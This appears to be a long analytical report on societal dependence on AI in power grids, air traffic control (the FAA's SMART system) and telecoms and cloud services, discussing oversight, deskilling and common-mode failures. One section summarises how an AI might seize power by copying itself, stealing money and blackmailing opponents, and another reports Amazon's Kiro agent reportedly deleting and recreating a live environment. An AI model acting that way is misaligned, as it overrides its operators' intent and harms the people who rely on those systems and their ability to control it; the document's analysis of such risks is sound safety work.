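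Slow adoption is a weak defence against dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example of a slow technology is electricity, which took some 40 years to show its benefits in factories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use electricity as an example of a technology nobody can switch off. Both are right, because decades of adoption gave people time to make electricity safer and also to build a society that would collapse without it. Most people accept this dependence because electricity has no aims and engineers understand it very well, so whether dependence is acceptable varies with the technology.

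The two camps now disagree less about this than readers might expect from their slogans. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that the pace of transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central, which for a grid company would mean keeping its fallback.

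They still disagree with people who think AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world shortly afterwards. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) calls this the "superintelligence perspective". If it is right, institutions would have years, not decades, to adapt. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, where rivals have no common regulator and the pressure to keep up may be strongest.

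### Can people keep control without checking everything?

People can keep control of an AI without approving each of its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring approval for every action works badly, because the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer the methods engineers already use for fast machinery. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automatic tools handle events that are too fast for people, while people control the reactor as a whole. Engineers can also give an AI access only to the equipment it needs, and install independent devices that stop it when a measurement passes a safe limit.

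Some of these methods do not depend on understanding the AI. For example, a simple, separate device could prevent any computer from disconnecting more than 2% of customers in an hour, and it would work just as well if no engineer could follow the AI's plan. A superintelligent AI might still find a harmful sequence of permitted actions, but it would have to work harder and more slowly, which gives people time to notice.

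Even with present AI, it is difficult to notice when a system is getting worse. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering promptly and in the right format while the quality of its answers declines. Monitors that look for outages still show a healthy service. A lending model, for example, may misjudge a new group of customers for months without going down. Grid operators could quickly detect a mismatch between supply and demand from physical measurements such as frequency and voltage, but they would find it harder to see that the AI was slowly reducing the safety margin.

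Sienicki and Sienicki express the race between AI and oversight as a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is what AI can do and C_control is people's capacity to govern it. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed scale and that a widening gap may still be safe for a time. The formula is a reminder to reassess controls whenever the AI changes, but it cannot show that the third step has happened.

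### Does lost skill come back?

Of the argument's claims, the best supported by current evidence is that people who rely on AI become less able to do the work without it. That evidence includes measured deskilling among doctors, but it is uncertain whether the loss is permanent.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which human capability drops abruptly once the AI's performance passes a critical threshold. In the model, people who then have to manage without the AI regain their skill orders of magnitude more slowly than they lost it. The paper compares this to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome while living in symbiosis with another organism. The comparison is limited, because that loss took 200 million years or more and people, unlike bacteria, can retrain. The paper acknowledges that existing evidence supports the rates at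 which skills decay, but that nobody has yet tested the threshold.

Institutions may also have a threshold. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines it as the point beyond which rebuilding human capacity would take so much sustained investment that no institution would find it reasonable while the AI works well. This seems more plausible than permanently losing the skill. A country that wanted a thousand grid operators could surely train them within several years, but an emergency might allow it only weeks.

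"Irreversible" is therefore accurate enough if it means that the dependence can't be undone in the time available, but usually too strong if it means forever. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) similarly argues that dependence becomes irreversible only past a threshold, and that designers can build in ways to recover. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills", in which people regularly do the work without the AI, and cites the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots should fly by hand more often.

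Drills would also test the claim that organisations won't use their authority to switch an AI off. A company that switches its AI off every month knows what to expect when it has to do so for real. There is little evidence of how organisations behave when they want to get rid of an AI they rely on, apart from the US military's attempt to remove an AI supplier.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. His main criticism is that society seems to watch passively as it moves towards disaster. He argues that both scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and neglect resistance, open conflict and the differences between countries. Examples of resistance include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811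 and 1812 and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Europe, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so he finds a uniform worldwide loss of control unlikely.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions people might use to resist. Jedlička's own account partly supports this. He expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", workers and firms whose livelihoods depend on AI, to defend its expansion. He also grants that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and that societies may not correct themselves in time when the technology is cleverer than they are.

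His criticism is strongest against the early steps. A union or a town council can stop a utility from dismissing its operators while they still work there. Ten years after the dismissals, removing the AI would cause a blackout, because the operators who could run the grid without it would be gone. Differences between countries help somewhat, because a country that kept its skills could teach others, but its operators would not know a foreign grid well enough to take it over in a crisis.

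### An AI that takes access nobody gave it

A different objection holds that caution about handing over infrastructure matters little, since a superintelligent AI could simply take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The Decoder quotes their conclusion that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. On that view, a grid company's choice of software makes little difference to the outcome, which depends on whether anyone builds the AI.

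Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how an AI might gain power without permission. It could copy itself to scattered data centres, steal money to pay for further projects and blackmail people who opposed it. Infrastructure would be fairly easy to attack, because its operators often leave known software flaws unfixed for years in systems that must run without interruption.

It is unclear whether such an attempt would succeed. A review in Lawfare lists this among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively answer, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Sienicki and Sienicki add that intelligence alone does not give an AI resources or authority. But an AI that already runs a power grid would not have to break through its defences and risk being caught with each attempt.

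The objection shows that refusing access is not enough. The fallback is still useful, because people who can run a grid by hand can cut it off from an intruder, whether human or AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are entirely right, no fallback would save anyone. But few of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were nearly that certain, and preparation could decide the outcome against an AI that is not all-powerful.

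### The cost of holding back a better system

Delay can also kill people if an AI would run a hospital or a grid more safely than its staff. Nobody counts these deaths, because avoidable errors look like ordinary bad luck. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of critical services altogether has to answer this objection, and the dangers of a hypothetical future AI are a poor reason to reject a narrow AI that works.

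Keeping a manual fallback gives up much less of the AI's benefit than refusing the AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI prevents 100 deaths a year compared with manual operation. Running the service by hand for one day a month, to keep the staff in practice, would lead to about three extra deaths a year, compared with 100 if the AI were refused. Planners could reduce the deaths from manual days by choosing quiet days, using simulators for the riskier exercises and keeping the AI ready to step in.

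Three deaths a year would still be hard to defend in public, particularly after ten years without an AI failure. The company would also have to keep paying people whose main job on most days was to be able to do work that the AI already did better.

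## Air traffic control and the FAA's SMART system

Since September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used AI to help plan the country's air traffic. Its SMART software predicts where too many aircraft will need the same runway or airspace, and recommends changes to schedules and routes. SMART is narrow prediction software, nowhere near superintelligent, and it cannot give pilots orders. Even so, people have raised many of the objections to it that they would raise to a far more capable AI.

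### Controllers and traffic managers

One of air traffic control's two jobs is to keep aircraft apart minute by minute. Each controller watches a runway or a block of airspace and tells pilots when to turn, climb, descend or wait. At cruising height over the United States, radar controllers normally keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Most of this high-altitude work happens in 22 air route traffic control centres.

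Traffic managers work hours ahead. They balance demand, the number of flights expected to use an airport or route, against capacity, the number it can safely handle. Suppose 40 flights are due to land at an airport between five and six o'clock, and low cloud will cut its capacity to 30. Traffic managers can hold ten of them at their departure airports, so passengers wait at the gate instead of circling in the air. The FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, coordinates this nationwide.

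SMART is a traffic management system. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for separating aircraft. A mistake in separation can kill people within a minute, while a mistake in traffic management usually causes delays first and becomes dangerous if it leaves controllers with more aircraft than they can handle.

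### From the contract to nationwide use

Three companies competed for the work: Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments; Thales, a French aerospace and defence group; and Air Space Intelligence, a much smaller firm. In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

The contract covers two products, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) and SMART. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release announcing the award, calls FMDS, the larger of the two, the new "technological backbone" of the Command Center. FMDS will estimate traffic and capacity across the country, and managers will use it to adjust flights. SMART is an enhancement within FMDS that is meant to prevent congestion before aircraft take off.

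On 21 September the FAA began using SMART in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that its first task was to help reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather.

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, was sceptical of the rollout. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that "a good conversation" with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had relieved some of Beyer's worries. But a week later he was one of more than two dozen lawmakers who asked the FAA to pause SMART until it answered their questions about testing, training and oversight.

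The FAA instead expanded SMART to the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November it announced that the system would cover all 22. In their letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, the lawmakers had written that they understood there would be a 90-day evaluation before any nationwide deployment. An evaluation of that length starting at the launch would have ended on 20 December, 40 days after the announcement. House Democrats have since taken the matter to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

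### What goes in, what comes out and who can refuse it

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty (a short-staffed centre can handle fewer aircraft). The software uses this data to predict congestion hours or days ahead, then recommends departure times, routes and arrival order.

*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes the steps a SMART recommendation goes through. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center, which sends them to individual facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. If everyone ignores a recommendation, the flights keep their existing plans, so SMART is decision support, the lowest of the four degrees of authority.

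It is less clear what an individual controller may refuse. According to an Ars Technica article reproduced in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), local controllers can decline SMART's recommendations, but according to Ryan, that choice belongs to local management. A controller can certainly turn an aircraft away from danger whatever the plan was. But the lawmakers wanted to know whether controllers could override a recommendation that their managers had already accepted, and whether anyone would record the override. If the records showed that controllers at a particular centre overrode one recommendation in five, the FAA would have a good reason to look for an error there.

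### Alaska Airlines' experience with Flyways

Air Space Intelligence had already sold similar software, called Flyways, to airlines. Alaska Airlines, which operates about 1,500 flights on a typical day, became the first to use it in 2021. The airline's dispatchers, who plan the flights, use Flyways to find routes that avoid bad weather, headwinds and congestion, but they still pick the route themselves.

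Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reports the airline's estimate that Flyways saves about a million gallons of fuel a year and has cut flying time by tens of thousands of hours. These two figures are hard to reconcile. In the FAA's early results, SMART saved about 80 gallons for every ten minutes of flying time saved, or 480 gallons an hour. At that rate, cutting 20,000 hours would save nearly ten million gallons. The hours may be a total since 2021, which would explain part of the gap, but outsiders cannot tell how the airline calculated either number.

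The dispatchers' reaction is perhaps better evidence. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, told Rose that they were sceptical at first and needed some convincing that Flyways was an aid that would not "run rogue". They accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results. This suggests that its recommendations were useful, since experienced dispatchers would soon have tired of bad ones. Such trust can also turn into automation bias.

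An airline's success with Flyways does not settle whether SMART will work. A dispatcher looks for the best route for one company's aircraft, while the FAA has to coordinate every company's aircraft in the same airspace, where a shortcut for one flight may delay several others. Delta and United also use the company's software. If SMART and the airlines' tools share code or data, which neither the FAA nor the company seems to have made clear, one fault could mislead the government's planners and the airlines' dispatchers at the same time. Airlines and the FAA now plan separately, which gives people a chance to notice when one forecast is wrong, and a common-mode failure of this kind would weaken that check. The FAA presents the separation as a problem because planners working from different data often discover a conflict only when the aircraft is at the gate or in the air, and it is right that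 this causes delays.

### Objections and replies

The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The lawmakers had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. If so, some of the people best placed to spot a bad recommendation had little or no time to learn what SMART's recommendations normally look like.

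The lawmakers also objected to the choice of Washington. The region's airspace is among the busiest in the country, and in January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The lawmakers warned that overworked staff are especially likely to rely too much on automated recommendations. This is a good argument for training staff before the launch, particularly as the United States is already short of controllers.

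The lawmakers' letter also cited recent incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably or breached other organisations' computers. These are weaker evidence about SMART because they involved AI agents that could act through software, whereas SMART, as the FAA describes it, produces forecasts and suggestions for people to read. Still, the lawmakers had to ask which AI models SMART contained, and the public has no detailed answer.

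Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace. That is a fair answer to the fear of software with its own aims, but it does little to address the fear of ordinary failure. Simple software can also be wrong, and a plan that sends too many aircraft towards one controller can cause trouble even though the controller is formally in charge. Bedford argues for SMART on the grounds that people make better decisions with better tools. He expects it to reduce controllers' workload by removing conflicts before departure, which would improve safety if it happens.

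Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, said when the company won the contract that the FAA was adopting "commercially proven technology". The airlines' main trade group welcomed the contract in June, but the lawmakers' letter quotes industry officials who thought in September that the new technology was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

*Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that many experts were sceptical of how the FAA was introducing SMART. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) cites critics who say the system won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems. These probably include staff shortages and old equipment. Better planning could make both easier to manage, but software can't fill vacant positions or repair equipment.

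### What the public knows about testing

The FAA appears to have published no safety evaluation of SMART, and the lawmakers had seen none by 9 October. They asked whether the agency had completed its usual safety risk assessment, whether it had shortened any reviews to meet the launch date, and how SMART performed in severe weather, with faulty data or during an outage. Ryan notes that the announcement on 10 November did not address their questions about testing and training. The FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly and kept the results private, but outsiders cannot check them.

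According to early results published by the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The savings total about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons over seven weeks. SMART helped reroute fewer than four flights a day, in a region whose three main airports handle well over a thousand a day. The FAA gave the *Dallas Morning News* one example, a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth that took a shorter route, but did not identify the flight.

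These figures are encouraging about efficiency, though traffic managers would have found some of the better routes anyway. They are weak evidence of safety, even if none of the 180 recommendations caused trouble. As a statistical rule of thumb, if all n trials succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 180 recommendations, that limit is about 1.7%. If one in every 200 recommendations caused trouble, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing no trouble in 180. A useful evaluation would also count the recommendations that staff rejected, record why, and compare the software's forecasts with what happened on days when it was wrong.

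### One bad forecast, from the data to the cockpit

An invented example shows where people would probably catch a mistake. At 11 a.m., one of SMART's weather feeds freezes, and the software keeps treating the old picture as current. A line of thunderstorms is moving towards Washington. The old picture shows a wide gap in the storms, so SMART recommends sending 30 afternoon flights through it, but the gap is actually closing.

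The specialists in Washington see the recommendation first. If they compare it with a separate weather display, they will notice that the storms have moved. But a main reason the FAA bought the new software was that staff had to consult "numerous screens and spreadsheets", and it wants to put all the critical data on one platform. That saves time on normal days, but it also means the specialists may check SMART's forecast against the same frozen weather data that produced it.

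The Command Center can see whether the plan clashes with others around the country, but it might not notice that the weather data is old, particularly once it works from the same platform. Managers at the local center are more likely to notice, because they know their own airspace and may already be hearing from pilots about the storms. They can decline the plan, but on a busy day, after weeks of good recommendations, they might not check it closely enough to find a reason to.

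The airlines' dispatchers and pilots provide another check before take-off, since a captain can refuse a route that looks unsafe. Suppose that 20 of the 30 flights have left anyway by three o'clock. The pilots see the storms on radar and ask to go around them. Controllers turn some aircraft, put others in holding patterns and stop accepting more from neighbouring centres. They keep the aircraft apart, so the forecasting error probably delays the passengers by an hour and uses some extra fuel. But it also gives the controllers much more work than necessary, and a tired controller with too many aircraft is more likely to make a separate, more dangerous mistake.

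People would be less likely to catch an error in the other direction. If SMART wrongly predicted that the gap would close, managers would hold 30 flights on the ground unnecessarily. Nobody would be in danger, and the airlines would attribute the delays to the weather. A small, steady bias would also be hard to spot. If the software overestimated a centre's capacity by 5% every day, controllers would be slightly overloaded each time, but no single forecast would look wrong.

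### What running without the software costs

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a failure in ordinary flight software, with no AI in it, forced Britain's air traffic company, NATS, to fall back on manual work. NATS had received a valid flight plan for a journey across British airspace. The plan included two places, thousands of miles apart, that had the same three-letter code. The software that processed flight plans could not determine where the aircraft would leave British airspace, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers unsafe data. The backup ran the same software and shut down too when it took over and processed the same plan.

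Controllers still had radar and radios, and they kept the aircraft in the air safely apart. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with several hundred when the software was working, so NATS severely restricted traffic. Engineers restored the system that afternoon, but the disruption lasted for days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. It affected more than 700,000 passengers.

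The fallback therefore worked very well for safety and poorly for capacity. Air traffic control has an advantage over a power grid or a hospital because it can reduce demand by keeping aircraft on the ground. The United States did that on 13 November 2026, three days after the FAA announced SMART's nationwide expansion. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that departures stopped for about five hours. According to unnamed sources, an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a crash. The administration blamed "overloaded" systems, according to Funk and Weissert (2026) in *Trump administration blames ‘overloaded’ systems for ground stop*, and neither explanation involves SMART.

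If SMART stopped working tomorrow, the damage would probably be small, because traffic managers planned without it until September and still have their older tools. The FAA will depend more on FMDS, which will be the Command Center's main system and supply data to other tools. Once the FAA has retired the old system and a generation of managers has trained only on the new one, an outage could be much more damaging. Buckendorf said in an interview that one of the hardest parts of introducing Flyways was that its users had made decisions from static displays for ten or twenty years. After another ten or twenty years with the newer tools, managers may find it hard to go back to static displays.

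### Could an AI keep aircraft apart?

Automation already separates aircraft in one narrow situation. When two airliners are on a dangerous course, their collision-avoidance systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told one crew to descend while its system was instructing it to climb. The crew followed the controller, the other crew descended as its own system instructed, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Regulators have since made it much clearer that pilots should follow the system over the controller. Any AI that directed aircraft alongside human controllers would need equally clear rules about whose instructions pilots should follow.

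Researchers are also working on AI that would do a controller's ordinary work. In 2021 NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter began Project Bluebird, which aims to develop AI that can control a section of airspace. They built a detailed computer model of British airspace in which AI agents direct simulated aircraft. They planned to move on to shadow trials, where the AI handles live traffic data alongside working controllers but its instructions never reach a pilot. Shadow trials are safe, but as soon as the controller does something different from the AI, researchers can no longer tell from the real traffic whether the AI's choice would have worked.

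The hardest technical problem would be proving that such an AI was safe enough. For some kinds of separation, aviation planners aim for no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours. By the same rule of thumb as before, showing this directly would take 600 million flight hours without a fatal accident, or roughly 30 years of flying by all US airlines. Developers would therefore have to rely on simulations, counts of near misses and perhaps mathematical proofs about simplified versions of the problem. AI has become very good at producing proofs, which should help, but a proof covers only situations that fit its assumptions. The AI would also need to send instructions reliably to every aircraft, including small ones whose pilots have only a voice radio, and to recognise when a pilot had misheard.

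The law is also written for human controllers. American pilots must generally obey air traffic control instructions, and the rules for issuing those instructions rely on trained people to use judgement when the rules do not fit. Someone hurt through a controller's negligence can sue the US government under a statute that covers its employees but excludes its contractors. If a contractor's software issued a fatal instruction, Congress or the courts would have to settle who was liable. Regulators would also have to decide who could switch the AI off and how many qualified controllers had to be on duty when they did.

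That last decision could remove much of the reason for using the AI. Suppose a controller can safely follow 15 aircraft in a block of airspace and an AI can follow 30. If the AI fails with 30 aircraft in the block, the controller cannot safely take over, and the aircraft cannot stop and wait. The FAA could limit the AI to 15, which would keep the human fallback but give up the extra capacity. Or it could allow 30 and depend on a second automatic system, which would have to differ enough from the first that the same flight plan could not stop both.

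## Communications networks and cloud services

The ground stop at American airports in November 2026 reportedly began with a fault in the network that connects air traffic control facilities. Hospitals, banks, power grids and AI services depend on similar networks. A hospital that rents a frontier model, for example, reaches it over the internet, and the model runs in a data centre that depends on the power grid.

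A telephone company whose network fails may be unable to call the engineers who could fix it. In July 2022 a configuration error took down the network of the Canadian company Rogers, cutting off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Some could not reach the emergency services. Rogers' engineers normally controlled their equipment through the network that had failed, and they used Rogers phones to talk to each other. The company had to send staff SIM cards from its competitors. AI played no part in this outage, but one caused by AI would leave engineers with the same problem.

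### How much of the work AI does

Telecoms companies use AI mainly to predict traffic, find faults and adjust equipment. A large mobile network produces more alarms in a day than its control room staff can read, so companies have good reason to automate. TM Forum, an industry association, grades their progress on a scale from 0 to 5, which its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) defines roughly as follows.

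| Level | Autonomy | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps staff monitor the network; people make every change |
| 1 | Assisted | Carries out a repetitive subtask that staff have set up |
| 2 | Partial | Adjusts particular equipment by fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional | Senses changes and adjusts some parts of the network, under policies that staff can reprogram |
| 4 | High | Predicts problems and acts across several parts of the network, using AI that keeps learning |
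| 5 | Full | Runs all services across all parts of the network, including partners' networks |

TM Forum's levels do not match the four degrees of authority that a grid company might give an AI, because even a Level 2 system can change a setting without anyone's approval, as an old protective relay does. At higher levels, the system covers more of the network and works out more for itself. TM Forum puts the biggest step between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, people still oversee the decisions. At Level 4, they set a goal, such as keeping calls from dropping, and the system chooses how to meet it, which is autonomous control, although the AI is far short of superintelligence.

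A company that announces Level 4 has usually reached it for one kind of work in one part of its network. Telecoms Tech News (2026) gives the example of NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network and received a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. Ericsson, the vendor, claims that its AI agent predicts the degradation, finds the cause, applies a fix and can reverse the fix, all without human intervention in the "standard operational flow". The agent's value depends on how often conditions fall outside that flow and who is on duty when they do.

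According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres cut back-office operations staffing by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%. Telkomsel, in Indonesia, reports a 6% improvement in repair times from a regional trial. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, said that its autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected. Staff could hardly have made that many by hand in time.

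All these figures come from companies that want to look advanced. Vendors such as Huawei, Ericsson and ZTE helped write TM Forum's blueprint, and they sell the equipment that raises a company's level. TM Forum has found its own scoring tool too subjective and is revising it.

The industry as a whole is further behind than the announcements suggest. By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 companies, but it places most companies between Levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company had reached Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, a rise that could be due to chance. The consultancy Accenture, by contrast, puts 79% of telecoms companies at Level 0 or 1. The two organisations must be measuring differently, which is a reason to treat both figures with caution.

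About a third of companies had introduced generative AI, which produces text and code, into network operations by March 2026. In an earlier survey, reported in *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), about a third of respondents thought that generative AI was too immature for network operations or should stay out of critical ones. Two equipment vendors sponsored that report, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the doubts.

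The research firm TeckNexus follows 50 companies and found none that had removed human reviewers from unusual cases, according to Telecoms Tech News. This is reassuring as long as the reviewers stay in practice. China Mobile's staffing cut saved money, but it may also have left fewer people able to take over if the automation fails, depending on which jobs were eliminated.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

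Many websites and apps run on computers rented from a few cloud companies. The largest is Amazon Web Services (AWS), and one of its most heavily used groups of data centres is in Northern Virginia. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault there took many unrelated services offline. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the fault in detail.

The fault began in the automation that keeps addresses up to date for DynamoDB, an AWS database. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into numerical addresses. One piece of software, the Planner, regularly writes a plan of which addresses to list. Three identical pieces of software, the Enactors, put the plans into effect. There are three so that the work continues if one fails. That night two of them interfered with each other:

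1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check at the start and did not repeat it.
4. The second Enactor, which was deleting out-of-date plans, deleted the old plan that had just come into use.

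DynamoDB's main address was now blank, and the deletion had left the records in a state no Enactor could repair. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand at 2.25 a.m. Pacific time, just over two and a half hours after the fault began.

Most of the disruption came after DynamoDB returned. The software that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to regularly renew its hold on each one. Holds expired during the outage, and the software then tried to renew so many at once that its attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers had to improvise a remedy, and they did not clear the queue until 5.28 a.m. A backlog of network settings then left newly started computers without working connections. Automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment and took it out of service, until engineers switched off part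 of that automation at 9.36 a.m. AWS dates the end of the event to 2.20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began, and some customers' data warehouses stayed unavailable until the next morning.

Computers that customers were already renting kept running during the AWS outage, but many of the services around them failed. The outage took down the messaging service Signal for hours, as heise online's *AWS Outage* reports, and also took ChatGPT offline. People who called companies that used Amazon's call-centre product heard busy tones or silence. The fault also affected customers in other parts of the world, some of whom could not query their data because a login check depended on systems in Virginia.

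The outage also hindered its own repair. Some of AWS's internal tools stopped working until engineers found a way round the fault at 1.15 a.m. Customers could not open support requests for nearly three hours. The support site had moved to another region, as designed, but a system that supplied account information gave invalid responses, so the site locked out legitimate users.

This was ordinary automation following rules that engineers had written, and no AI made any of the decisions. It is therefore evidence about dependence and common-mode failure, not about how AI behaves. Having three Enactors protected AWS if one broke down, but all three shared the same code and records, and the fault arose because there was more than one.

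AWS's engineers could reconstruct the sequence of events step by step and disable the address automation worldwide while they corrected it. They might not be able to do the same with an advanced AI. One of the company's repairs was to limit how much capacity a single traffic-distribution system can remove when health checks fail. A simple safeguard of this kind would also restrain an AI.

### An AI coding tool and a deleted system

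AI was involved in a smaller AWS interruption two months later, though Amazon denies that AI caused it. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

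Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, Amazon also argued that AI's involvement was a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The newspaper also described a second incident, and Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS entirely false.

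The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but disputes what was to blame. An agent's permissions determine what it can delete, but they do not explain why it chose to delete something. A human engineer with the same access could have done the same, though most would probably have hesitated. If the newspaper is right, this was a minor case of misalignment, because the agent used a method its users had not intended. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution whichever account is correct.

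A similar dispute followed in March, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and somebody removed the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That looks like automation bias, and it is somewhat at odds with the company's statement to the press that the cause was "unrelated to AI".

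Amazon has also said that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if the error rate per change is the same, an engineer with an agent can make many more changes in a day, and so more mistakes.

### One fault in ten networks

A faulty update to security software caused the best-known recent common-mode failure. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent the update to computers running Microsoft Windows, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of Windows machines had crashed, but the damage was widespread because many organisations that run critical services had bought the same product.

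Sharing an AI model between communications networks changes their risk of failure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has ten networks, each run by an AI and each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The ten AIs might fail independently, or all ten networks might rely on one model and fail whenever it does.

| | Ten independent AIs | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
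| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one network fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | about 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

The first figure in the last row is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is effectively zero. The shared model gives the country fewer years with a failure, and each network's owner faces the same 1% risk either way, so an owner who thinks only about its own network has no reason to avoid the popular model. The country does have a reason, because ten failures at once are much worse than ten separate ones. When only one network fails, its customers can borrow a neighbour's phone and its engineers can buy a competitor's SIM card. If harm grows with the square of the number of networks down, the shared model causes about nine times as much harm on average.

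Real networks would fall somewhere between the two columns. If only a tenth of each network's risk comes from something common to all ten, the chance of losing them all is still about 0.1% a year, or once in a thousand years. The best argument for a shared model is that it might be better tested than ten separate ones. If better testing cut its failure rate to 0.1% a year, the country would lose all ten networks just as rarely and have far fewer small failures. Companies that share a model can also install updates on different days, which would have contained much of the CrowdStrike damage.

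### Whether several suppliers would help

Buying AI from different suppliers protects well against some common-mode failures. One supplier's bad update, bankruptcy or stolen password need not affect the others, as long as they don't all run in the same cloud region. Using different suppliers protects less against mistakes that their models share, and several groups of researchers have found that models share many.

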